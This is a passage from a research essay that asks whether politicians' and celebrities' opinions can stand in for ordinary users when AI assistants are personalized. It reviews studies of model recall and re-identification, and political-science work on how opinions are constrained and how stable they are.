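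For real people less famous than party leaders, language models are usually less accurate the more obscure the person is. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found this pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both did badly on academics, and GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly even about the most prominent ones. Five of the fifty people in WikiPersona are AI professors, although they are well-known ones such as Yoshua Bengio. In a similar test on biographies in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B was substantially less accurate about people who are rarely mentioned.

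However, the pattern varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three newer models on 600 subjects, not only people, and measured each subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in the database Wikidata. In the table, recall is the share of known facts that a model produced, and precision is the share of its claims that were correct. The values in each cell run from the least popular third of subjects to the most popular third.

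| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 34%, 47% | 69%, 64%, 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35%, 37%, 47% | 37%, 43%, 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9%, 9%, 9% | 46%, 43%, 43% |

GPT-5.4 produced more of the facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its claims were correct. Llama 4 Scout produced few of the facts about any subject, however popular. Questions about famous subjects can also hide differences between models. *Eureka* (2024) found that most models performed similarly on questions about popular authors but differed much more on questions about obscure ones.

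These tests measure factual knowledge, and a person's preferences are probably harder to recall than their birthplace. They also don't cover ordinary users, since even the least popular subject in *Beyond Questions* has a Wikidata entry.

### Does hiding the name prevent recall?

Hiding a person's name, as Tang and colleagues did for the inferred descriptions, works only if the remaining details don't identify the person. *Man vs the machine* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) tested this with 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities, from which software had removed names, dates, places and other identifying details. GPT-3.5 named the right celebrity 72.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for human participants in an earlier study. When it was wrong, it often named a similar person, such as Meryl Streep instead of Judi Dench. Even a wrong guess like that could help a model predict the person's opinions.

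A language model's ability to identify a person from anonymized text depends on how famous the person is. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) found that larger models could identify people from Wikipedia pages with the names masked, but that models could not identify the people in anonymized Swiss court rulings.

Current models can recognize people who are much less famous. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. With direct identifiers removed, three open models named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews from memory alone. The best models with web search reached about 48%. Wen and Li then masked all named entities, such as companies and places, in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in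 85% of them.

WikiPersona's examples contain less information about a person than a biography or an interview, and in the two sets of descriptions that Tang and colleagues print, the models seem to have inferred the details without recognizing the person. From four of Ian McKellen's examples, Zephyr described a professional writer and historian named Sarah Johnson. GPT-4 described the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as someone with a background in technology and used the pronoun "his". Political examples might make the person easier to identify. Yeste and colleagues removed names from the Spanish leaders' posts, but a post that speaks for the government can only come from Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. A simple check would be to ask the model to name the person behind each set of examples, then report accuracy separately for the people it recognizes and those it doesn't.

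## Are public figures' opinions more tightly linked than other people's?

To infer an ordinary user's opinions, a model has to estimate how much one opinion reveals about another. Among politicians it often reveals a lot, but among voters it usually reveals much less and sometimes points in the opposite direction. The best-known evidence is a comparison that Converse published in 1964.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

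Converse compared people who ran for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate from the same year. The two groups answered similar questions about seven issues. Four were domestic: employment, federal aid to education, federal housing, and fair employment rules against racial discrimination. Three were foreign: economic aid, military aid and isolationism. (Instead of military aid, the public answered a question about keeping American soldiers abroad.)

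For each pair of issues, Converse calculated a coefficient devised by the statisticians Goodman and Kruskal, now usually called gamma. It is based on pairs of people who differ on both issues. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the same person is more liberal on both issues, and $D$ the number in which one person is more liberal on the first issue and the other person on the second. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

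If gamma is 1, whichever of two people is more liberal on the first issue is always more liberal on the second. If it is 0, this happens half the time, so the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

For employment and housing, gamma was 0.59 among the candidates. In about 80% of pairs of candidates who differed on both issues, the one who was more liberal on employment was also more liberal on housing. Among the public, gamma was 0.08, so the same was true of 54% of such pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

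Converse averaged these coefficients, ignoring their signs:

| Pairs | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Even the public's opinions on different domestic issues were less closely linked to each other than the candidates' opinions on domestic issues were to their opinions on foreign policy. Converse notes that some of the few links in the public's opinions came from the college graduates and close followers of politics in the sample, so the rest of the public's opinions must have been even less closely linked.

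The gap varied by issue. For employment and fair employment rules, gamma was 0.35 among the candidates and 0.34 among the public. A model trained on the candidates could have applied that one link to voters with little error.

Converse also points out that the candidates' answers would suit factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated answers with a few underlying dimensions. Textbooks advise against using it on data like the public's answers. A personalization method that learned its shared components from politicians would therefore probably find a strong left-right component that describes most voters poorly.

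### How opinions come in bundles

Logic explains little of how tightly the candidates' opinions are linked. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a religious community whose members were celibate, dressed plainly and stayed out of politics. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to reject new technology too, but the Shakers prized it and built a prototype of the washing machine. Similarly, the American temperance movement seemed a natural part of the small-town right by the 1960s, but it had important allies on the urban left about eighty years earlier.

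Converse argued that a tiny minority of people combine positions into a belief system and spread it as a package, and that others then come to see the package as a natural whole. To absorb it, they have to learn which positions go together and perhaps also why, which is much harder. Converse expected most Americans to have heard that communists are atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection.

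People who rarely follow politics get little of either kind of information, so they don't learn the package. Converse used interviews from 1956 to estimate how many Americans had learned it. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative when they discussed parties and candidates. Another 9% mentioned such a scale but made little use of it or seemed unsure what it meant. The largest group, 42%, talked about which social groups a party would help or hurt.

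One man in the interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich, and he was a working man. But he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. An assistant with "strong socialist" in its notes would probably get his view of public housing wrong, even though he had described himself sincerely.

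On this account, constraint depends on how closely someone follows a subject, so fame alone shouldn't produce it. Converse expected newspaper editors and political writers to resemble the candidates. He also predicted the same contrast between clergy and churchgoers on religious controversies, though he had no data on this. If he was right, a public figure's opinions could be tightly linked on one subject and loosely linked on another. Gordon Ramsay's views on food are probably highly constrained, but his views on taxes and foreign aid may be no more constrained than his customers'.

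Ordinary people's opinions can also be tightly linked when they all concern a group those people care about. Converse thought the public's opinions could be even more tightly linked than those of elites if every question was about something that clearly helped or hurt the same visible group. His example was a set of questions about Black Americans that covered jobs, housing, schools, voting and sports. Someone with strong feelings about the group could answer all of them consistently without a broader ideology. A model trained on data from politicians might miss this kind of link if it predicted every opinion from left-right ideology alone.

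### Links that point the other way

A model could adjust for weaker links by making less confident predictions, but this wouldn't help if the links were reversed, as some were in Converse's data. In the 1950s, liberal politicians tended to favor both federal aid to education and an active role abroad. Gamma for these two positions was 0.35 among the candidates but -0.17 among the public, so voters who favored aid to education were slightly more likely to be isolationist. If two voters differed on both issues, the one who was keener on aid to education was also the more internationalist only about 42% of the time, so predictions based on the candidates' pattern would have been wrong more often than right. As Converse says, it would have been better to assume no connection.

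The averages in the table hide this problem because they ignore signs. With the signs kept, the average for the twelve domestic-foreign pairs is still 0.24 among the candidates but falls to 0.02 among the public. So, on average, views on domestic issues helped predict views on foreign issues among the candidates but were almost no help among the public.

### Later comparisons

Researchers have since found the same contrast in several other countries. In 1971, members of the Dutch parliament and a sample of the Dutch public answered the same seven questions. The average correlation was 0.49 among the members and 0.12 among the public, according to Thomassen's figures, cited in Veerman's *Belief Publics or Elites?* (1981). Converse and Pierce later reported that opinions were more tightly linked among members of the French National Assembly than among the French public.

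In the United States, Jennings (1992) found the same among delegates to the national party conventions. *A Comparison of the Structure of Elite and Mass Political Attitudes* (Lupton, 2015) extended this comparison to six presidential elections between 1980 and 2004. Lupton estimated how closely people's overall positions on economic issues were related to their overall positions on cultural ones. The method treats each answer as an imperfect sign of an underlying position, so it partly corrects for careless or noisy answers. In 2000, the correlation between economic and cultural positions was 0.88 among delegates and 0.54 among the public.

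Lupton also divided the public into thirds by political sophistication, a measure combining interest in the campaign, participation in it and the interviewer's rating of the person's knowledge. The correlation was 0.32 in the lowest third, 0.56 in the middle third and 0.64 in the highest. Lupton found people who matched the delegates only in a much smaller group, never more than 5% of the sample, who were extremely interested, very well informed and active in the campaign. In this group, self-described ideology and economic opinions were linked about as strongly as among delegates in every year except 1988, when the group was very small. Jennings had found no part of the public that came close to the delegates.

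Lupton concludes that delegates differ from the public because they know more about politics and are more involved in it, rather than because elites are a different kind of person. If so, a senator might be a reasonable stand-in for the few users who follow politics as closely as a delegate does, but would be a poor one for users who are not involved in politics.

There is much less evidence on public figures outside politics. *Attitude constraint and stability among elite and mass in Sweden* (1996) compared members of parliament, elites outside parliament and the public on the same questions. Members of parliament had the most constrained opinions, followed by the other elites and then the public. Within the public, party members had the most constrained opinions, followed by other voters and then nonvoters. This fits Converse's view that constraint depends on involvement in politics. It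 also suggests that a prominent person outside politics would fall between a senator and an ordinary voter, although actors and athletes may be less involved in politics than the Swedish elites were.

Veerman suggests that the public's low scores may instead come from combining groups whose opinions are organized in opposite ways. In a 1971 survey of 1,302 Danes, the average correlation among 32 political statements was only about 0.10, but a low average like this can occur even when opinions are linked within each group. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.5 in one half of a population and -0.5 in the other, with the same averages and spreads in both. The overall correlation is then zero, even though each half has a clear pattern.

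To look for such groups, Veerman took 128 Danes with strong views on both economic policy and trust in politicians, and split them by how they combined the two. Three other correlations were insignificant in the full group but significant in both subgroups, with opposite signs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one subgroup had only 43 people and the split itself could have produced some of the reversals. For example, if a third opinion is related to economic views, making economic views and trust correlate positively in one subgroup and negatively in the other will tend to reverse the third opinion's correlation with trust.

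Still, if Veerman's explanation were correct, it would help personalization, because ordinary users would have several patterns of opinion that a model could learn. But the model would have to learn them from ordinary users, since politicians may share only one or two of those patterns.

### Has the American public become more like its politicians?

Much of this evidence is decades old, and American politics has since become more polarized. If voters have learned which positions go with each party, politicians might be better stand-ins for them than in 1958.

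Several researchers have reported such a change before, finding that constraint rose substantially between 1956 and 1972. *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* (1978) argues that it probably didn't rise much and that changes in the survey questions explain the reported increase.

Voters can choose a party that better matches the opinions they already have, or their opinions can become more closely linked to one another. *Partisans without constraint* (2008) looked for both changes in US election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Opinions became substantially more correlated with party, but there was little evidence that they became more correlated with each other. These results suggest that an assistant could have inferred more about a user's opinions from their party in 2004 than in 1972, but hardly more from their view on a single issue.

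Lupton did find that opinions became more tightly linked over roughly the same period, but almost entirely among the most sophisticated third of the public. In this group, the correlation between economic and cultural positions rose from 0.64 to 0.71 between 2000 and 2004. It fell from 0.56 to 0.36 in the middle third and stayed at about 0.31 in the lowest third.

Newer studies suggest that opinions have become more tightly linked among the wider public. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, finds that the share of the electorate whose views are constrained by ideology has "risen dramatically" since the early 1960s. Kozlowski and Murphy, whose work features in the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, find that people increasingly align their positions across issues as well as with their party. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman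 (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that only some Republicans and Democrats have polarized across whole areas of policy.

The newest of these studies, Young, Ackland and colleagues' *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (2026), used an algorithm to sort US survey respondents from 1988 to 2024 into clusters with similar opinions. According to QOSHE's *U.S. political polarization started a lot earlier than you might expect* (2026), the study used more than 35,000 responses and estimated that issue polarization has grown by 64% since the late 1980s, with a steady rise from 2008. The University of Cambridge reports that the left and right clusters moved further apart but kept the same size and the same internal range of opinion.

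This measures distance rather than constraint, but the two are related. Suppose people form two clusters of equal size, and opinions on two issues are uncorrelated within each. Any overall correlation then comes from the distance between the clusters. If that distance grew by 64% on both issues and the spread within each cluster stayed the same, a correlation of 0.10 would rise to about 0.23. That would be a large change for pollsters, but one opinion would still only weakly predict the other.

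The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, mostly among people who follow politics, but it has not closed. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) cite a 2019 estimate that only about 20–40% of the US public hold constrained opinions. They also put the same 16 questions to 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists, political professionals and finance workers, and to two online samples of the public. The questions covered rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the finance industry. The average correlation between answers on different subjects was 0.22 in the elite sample, and 0.06 and 0.00 in the two public samples.

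None of the three samples was representative, and Coppock and Green did not correct these correlations for noisy answers. Correcting them would have raised the correlations. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) argues that researchers have overstated how incoherent and unstable the public's opinions are. But noise would have to be much worse in the public samples to explain the whole difference.

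### Does changing one opinion change the others?

Converse used "constraint" in two senses: whether opinions go together at one time (static constraint), and whether a change in one makes a person change others (dynamic constraint). Someone could have highly consistent opinions in the first sense but still change their mind on one issue without reconsidering the rest.

Coppock and Green tested this by randomly assigning people in their three samples to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. Each piece argued for a libertarian position on one of the four subjects and criticized government waste or interference in markets. A reader who applied that criticism consistently might become less supportive of government in the other three areas too.

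The pieces were persuasive on their own subjects, where 39 of 48 estimated effects were statistically significant. But only 9 of 144 effects on other subjects were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The average effect on other subjects was 1.4% of the average effect on the subject of the piece.

Elites' opinions were more closely linked than other people's to begin with, but elites responded to persuasion much like everyone else. Persuading them on one subject had no detectable effect on their opinions about other subjects. The estimate for elites is less precise, however. The average spillover was 6% of the direct effect, and the data are consistent with a spillover of up to about 26%.

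A second experiment used more closely related questions. Some respondents read a question asking whether employers "who have deeply held religious convictions" should be allowed to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Adding the quoted words raised support by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It did not clearly raise support for excusing local officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, although answers to these and other related questions were correlated at 0.3 to 0.7.

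In a third test, Coppock and Green reanalyzed and repeated an experiment by Trump and White in which a graph made the rise in US income inequality look either small or large. The share of people who believed inequality had increased was roughly 25 percentage points higher among those shown the more dramatic graph. That graph lowered belief that the economic system is fair by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in the repeat. Neither drop was statistically significant, though a small effect is still possible.

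These experiments may miss people with dynamically constrained opinions, because such people could be harder to persuade. At least one study, by Broockman and Kalla and cited by Coppock and Green, did find that doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's opinions on gay rights. But the overall evidence suggests that a new argument usually changes the opinion it addresses without changing related ones.

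Coppock and Green suspect that elites came to have such consistent opinions because other people criticize them when they are inconsistent. As a first test, they asked members of the public whether they wanted a smaller or larger government, and then whether it should spend more or less on education. Between 24% and 30% gave conflicting answers. Coppock and Green pointed out the conflict to a random half of these people and then asked about five other areas of spending.

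Among those who had said they wanted a smaller government, the reminder lowered support for spending by about 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from -1 to 1. The results for people who wanted a larger government were too imprecise to be informative. So at least some people become more consistent when someone points out a contradiction. The experiment did not test whether criticism makes politicians' opinions consistent. If it does, their consistency comes partly from working in politics, and a model should not predict the same consistency for a user whose opinions nobody monitors.

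The experiments also matter for how a model represents ideology. A common approach is to give each person $i$ a position $\theta_i$ on a left-right scale and to write their opinion on issue $j$ as

$$o_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the issue is tied to ideology and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the opinion. The formula can be useful for prediction. If a new user supports a flat tax, the model can raise its estimate of how conservative they are and adjust its other guesses a little. The size of the adjustment should come from data on ordinary people, because the values of $\lambda_j$ for politicians would make it too large.

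Treating $\theta_i$ as a cause is riskier. Suppose a user who has long opposed a flat tax reads an article and now supports it. A model that attributes the change to ideology will move its estimate of the user's ideology to the right and favor more conservative answers about veterans' health care. In Coppock and Green's experiments, such a change usually affected only $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for that issue. The assistant should therefore update its record of the user's view on the flat tax and leave its record of the user's other views unchanged until the user discusses them. The same seems to apply when the user is a senator.

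## How stable are ordinary people's opinions?

A voter who supports both a flat tax and more childcare spending may hold both views firmly, or may have picked one answer more or less at random. Either case weakens the links between opinions in a survey. Converse considered whether ordinary people's opinions might be as organized as politicians', with each person organizing them differently. If so, people should give the same answers when interviewed again, but often they did not. Lauderdale and colleagues later attributed about three-sevenths of the variation in Americans' answers on prominent issues to this kind of instability. Political scientists still disagree about its cause, which matters for personalization because a model could eventually learn a user's opinion under only some of the possible causes.

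### Three interviews in four years

Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had picked a side by tossing a coin.

People's party loyalties were far more stable than their opinions on any issue. Opinions on school desegregation and fair employment rules were the most stable of the issue opinions, and those on foreign aid were among the least stable. The least stable of all were opinions on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, with a retest correlation of 0.24 between 1956 and 1958. Converse noted that experts would probably have called this the most ideological question in the set.

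The third interview gave him a clue about the cause. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. Gradual changes of mind would not produce this pattern, because the correlation between answers would weaken over time. If it was 0.5 over two years, it should be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over four.

Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups on any given issue. One has fixed opinions, and the other answers as if at random every time. The second group's answers are non-attitudes, since no opinion underlies them. In the simplest version of this model, 13 people in 20 choose the same side when asked twice, because 6 have fixed opinions and 7 of the other 14 repeat their first answer by chance.

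Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. People who stayed on the same side are a mixture of the two groups, and Converse calculated how strongly their answers should correlate. For the private-business question, the predicted correlations were 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

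Other issues fit less well. In one example, the two correlations were 0.07 and 0.35. Converse thought a small third group had really changed their minds on these issues.

Converse found that people who had raised a subject on their own in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, nearly as stable as party loyalty. He therefore did not conclude that most people have no political opinions. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". The issue public for private business was less than 20% of the electorate, and none of the eight issues had one that was clearly a majority. These groups overlapped only partly, so one person might care about race but know little about foreign aid.

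Converse found that among people who belonged to the issue publics for two issues, opinions on those issues were linked much more like the opinions of congressional candidates. Much of the gap in constraint between the public and the candidates therefore came from people who had no stable opinion on at least one of the issues. A model that learned from politicians might do reasonably well on two issues a user cares about, but badly when it extends the pattern to a third that the user has never considered.

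### Vague questions

Achen (1975) argued that people's answers were inconsistent because the questions were vague. Someone with a settled view on public housing has to relate it to a general statement about government and private business, and may read that statement differently two years later. Achen estimated how much noise this vagueness produced and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency.

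The argument depends on a correction for measurement error. Suppose each answer $y$ is the sum of the person's true opinion and a random error. The reliability of the question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true opinions. If the question is equally reliable both times and the errors are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \text{reliability} \times r_{\text{true}}$$

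where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between people's true opinions on the two occasions. With an observed correlation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.5, true stability is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Answers that look erratic could come from people who hardly ever change their minds.

Researchers can estimate reliability from three interviews. Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and so on. If true opinions change step by step, true stability over the whole period is the product of the stabilities over its two halves, and

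$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

In Converse's data the three correlations were about equal, so this formula gives a reliability equal to the observed correlation and a true stability of 1. Converse took this pattern as a sign of random answers, but it would also appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions measured it poorly.

The correction cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose half the people in a population have fixed opinions, split evenly between the two sides, and the other half answer each time by tossing a coin. All three correlations are 0.5, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.5 and perfect true stability, although half the people have no opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) makes the same objection to some later studies, which treat all the randomness as measurement error and remove it, including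 any that comes from weak or conflicted opinions.

A better test is to compare well-informed people with everyone else. If the questions cause the instability, both groups' answers should be about equally unstable. Achen found almost no difference, but Zaller reports that later researchers with richer data usually found that better-informed people gave more stable answers. How well informed people were still explained only part of the randomness.

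Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) reduced the noise by averaging many questions on the same subject. Averaging partly cancels the errors but keeps the opinion the questions share. For example, if true opinions and errors vary equally, a single question has a reliability of 0.5, an average of four has 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and an average of 25 has 0.96. Real questions gain less because they don't all measure the same opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) report in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that, in a US panel from 1972 to 1976, going from one economic question to four raised the average retest correlation from 0.43 to 0.61.

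This improvement doesn't show where the noise came from, because averaging reduces any independent noise, whether people misread the question, were torn between two views or had never thought about the subject.

An average is also less specific than what an assistant usually needs. Averaging a user's answers to twenty-five economic questions may show that they lean slightly left on economics, and that leaning may be very stable. But if they ask about rent control, the assistant needs their view of rent control, which could still be unstable or not exist.

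### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

A third explanation is that people have real but conflicting thoughts about an issue. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, call these thoughts "considerations", meaning reasons to favor one side. They assume that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to.

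In May, one survey respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government services and spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers reflected something the teacher really thought.

Zaller and Feldman measured considerations using a 1987 survey of 457 people, 360 of whom were re-interviewed a month later. It covered job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Some respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Others had to discuss both sides of the question before answering. About 75% of those who discussed the question first showed some conflict or ambivalence, compared with 36–48% of those who answered first.

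People with conflicting thoughts also changed their answers more. In the group that explained their answers afterward, 87–96% of people whose comments all pointed the same way stayed on the same side a month later, compared with only 50–59% of those whose comments were evenly split. The theory predicts this pattern, but there were only 7 to 11 evenly split people per question. The results for the other group were weaker, which Zaller and Feldman blame mainly on errors in classifying the comments.

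People's comments in a single interview hardly predicted whether they would change sides. The conflict in their comments appeared only when Zaller and Feldman combined both interviews. The teacher, for example, sounded certain each time. An assistant that had talked with such a user only once would have no reason to doubt what it learned.

Under this theory, people have a stable leaning even when their answers change. Suppose half of people lean left and half lean right, and each person gives the answer they lean toward 77.4% of the time. Then 65% of people would take the same side twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20, even though nobody answers purely at random.

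Converse's test would not distinguish the two-group model from one in which everyone has a leaning. If everyone has a leaning, someone who answers left and then right is as likely to lean left as right, so the second answer still doesn't help predict the third. Both models also predict the same share of people taking the same side in all three interviews, just under half. With a fourth interview, the predictions would differ only slightly, with about 39% taking the same side all four times under the two-group model and 36% if everyone had a leaning. Converse's near-perfect fit is therefore good evidence against gradual change, but weak evidence that most people had no opinion. Converse acknowledged that a continuous range of leanings could explain the other issues, but he found it implausible for the private-business question.

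Hill and Kriesi later analyzed panels with four interviews. Freeder and colleagues describe the results as more consistent with Converse's and Zaller's accounts than with measurement error.

### Knowing where the parties stand

Freeder and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had compared the wrong groups. General political knowledge includes facts, such as who holds which office, that may have little to do with having an opinion on health insurance. They looked instead at whether people knew which positions go with which party.

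The 1972–76 panel asked people for their own positions on four economic issues: taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and aid to Black Americans and other minorities. It also asked where the presidential candidates stood. Freeder and colleagues counted an issue as correct if the person placed the more liberal candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. They then averaged each person's own four positions and calculated retest correlations:

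| Issues placed correctly | Retest correlation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 8% |

The 0.88 is imprecise because the top group probably had only about 30 people. Its rough 95% interval is 0.75 to 0.94, still clearly above the bottom group's interval of about 0.2 to 0.5. Splitting the same respondents into fifths by general political knowledge gave a much smaller range of correlations, from 0.57 to 0.67. Across the US and British panels with four economic questions, the average correlation was 0.82 for people who got every issue right and 0.34 for those who got none right.

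These results are hard to explain by vague questions alone, since everyone answered the same questions. Averaging more questions also did little to raise the correlation for people who placed none of the issues correctly. Freeder and colleagues calculate that if measurement error were the only source of noise, the true stability of this group's opinions would be about 0.36. For a longer set of 25 economic questions, they had to group people by general knowledge instead. The correlation was 0.86 in the most knowledgeable fifth of the public but only 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth.

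Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it than when they didn't. Careful survey-taking wouldn't explain this gap, because a careful person would be careful on both kinds of issue.

On most issues, however, even people who knew where their party stood had very unstable opinions if they disagreed with it. The exceptions included abortion and marijuana, which people can judge without following politics closely.

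Only an estimated 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Depending on the panel, 25–50% of the US public belonged to groups with a retest correlation of at least about 0.70. Of the people who knew the parties' positions on an issue, 70–80% also agreed with their own party, which lowers the range to about 20–40%. The estimate depends on the cutoff for "stable", and the table shows no sharp boundary between people with and without opinions.

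The evidence from the older panels may also be out of date. *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Turney, 2021) finds that knowledge of the parties' positions has spread considerably since the 1970s. It also finds, in an experiment, that the usual way of asking probably underestimates this knowledge among less educated people. Both findings suggest that more Americans may have stable opinions now than the older panels imply.

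Freeze and Montgomery disagree more fundamentally. They analyzed panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas, among people at every level of political sophistication. But they used a form of factor analysis, which, like averaging, probably removes some of the randomness that comes from the person along with the randomness that comes from the question.

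People can hold stable opinions that matter little to them. Zaller cites research by Lenz in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions but gave them little weight when they voted. A user might consistently repeat their party's position on trade but not care whether an assistant's answers reflect it.

### The same question a few minutes later

Two years is long enough for people to learn something new. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the same question twice in one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Most of the questions ask people to choose between two political candidates described by a list of characteristics. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question.

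Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer within minutes, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse's respondents switched sides about 35% of the time over two years, so much of the instability he found might have appeared within minutes too, although he asked about policies rather than candidates.

Jenke and King tested whether better questions would make people's answers more consistent. They compared four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study with older versions that had flaws such as missing labels or two questions in one. None of the improvements significantly changed how often people contradicted themselves. Jenke and King also put the same lead-in question before both copies of the main question, so that the same considerations would come to mind each time. That made almost no difference either, which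 is evidence against Zaller and Feldman's explanation, at least for choices like these.

Their own explanation is that human choice is partly random even when people know what they want. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four races. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of people did not. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half of the respondents chose partly at random.

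How often people changed their answers depended partly on circumstances. People with only two seconds to answer were no more consistent than if they had answered at random, but with about ten seconds or more, the share who changed their answer leveled off at 22%. People who said they were very preoccupied before the survey contradicted themselves 13 percentage points more often than those who were not preoccupied at all. People also changed their answers more often on harder questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer about environmental regulation, where a move of even one point on a seven-point scale counted as a change.

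These experiments show that someone with a clear preference may still choose the other option now and then. Preference pairs require similar quick choices, and people who rate AI answers also contradict themselves. But the experiments don't show that non-attitudes are rare. Jenke and King reject non-attitudes as an explanation mainly by citing decades of research in which people's survey answers followed consistent patterns, and such patterns could appear even if many respondents had no opinion.

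### Politicians asked twice

Converse had no repeated surveys of the same politicians, so he used voting records in Congress to estimate that about 18 in 20 members would take the same side of an issue two years later. In the simple version of his model, 16 of those 20 would have fixed opinions and 4 would answer at random, compared with 6 and 14 among the public. He also reasoned that the candidates' opinions must be stable because they correlated closely with one another, which random answers wouldn't do. But party pressure can also keep votes the same, so the estimate from voting records may exaggerate how stable members' own opinions are.

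Later studies surveyed elites directly. Freeder and colleagues cite Converse and Pierce's 1986 study of France and Jennings's study of US convention delegates as evidence that elites' opinions are much more stable than the public's on identical questions. This suggests that question wording isn't the only source of noise, since it should have affected both groups in much the same way.

However, elites could have a higher retest correlation because their opinions are further apart, even if they answer no more carefully and have just as many doubts. Suppose the errors have a variance of 1 in both groups, and true opinions never change. If true opinions also have a variance of 1 among the public, the retest correlation is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If politicians are more polarized and their opinions have a variance of 4, it is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The same problem affects the comparison between people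 who do and don't know the parties' positions, since those who know them have more extreme views. Freeder and colleagues got similar results with measures other than correlations, so spread probably doesn't fully explain that difference.

Their findings suggest another reason to expect stability in politicians. Ordinary people's opinions were most stable when they knew where both parties stood and agreed with one of them. A senator knows both parties' positions and usually agrees with one, but in the 1972–76 panel, only 8% of respondents knew the candidates' positions on all four issues. Testing a personalization method only on senators would mean testing it on people who resemble this small group. An actor or athlete who ignores politics might be as unstable as anyone else, but we couldn't tell from a dataset like WikiPersona, because a language model chose the answers. When Jenke and King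 gave their survey to 1,500 respondents simulated by Claude, the simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than real ones.

### When to collect more data and when to hold back

If a user has a stable preference that each choice reveals imperfectly, the remedy is more data. Suppose the user prefers short answers and picks the shorter one 77% of the time. A model that sees one choice has a 77% chance of learning the right preference. If it goes with the majority of five independent choices, the chance rises to about 92%.

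More data can be misleading when a user has no preference. If someone chooses between two options by tossing a coin five times, there is a three in eight chance that they will choose the same option at least four times. A model could easily treat this pattern as a preference and start tailoring its answers to it. It would do better to require stronger evidence before personalizing, and until then to give a balanced answer or ask what the user wants.

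If Zaller and Feldman are right, an assistant should record a person's competing concerns rather than a single position. A note that the teacher "wants more government spending" would be wrong a month later, but a note that the teacher worries about school funding and also thinks government is too big would still be correct. The assistant could use both concerns when the teacher asks about a budget proposal. It should also be careful with its own wording, since mentioning schools first might affect the teacher's answer.

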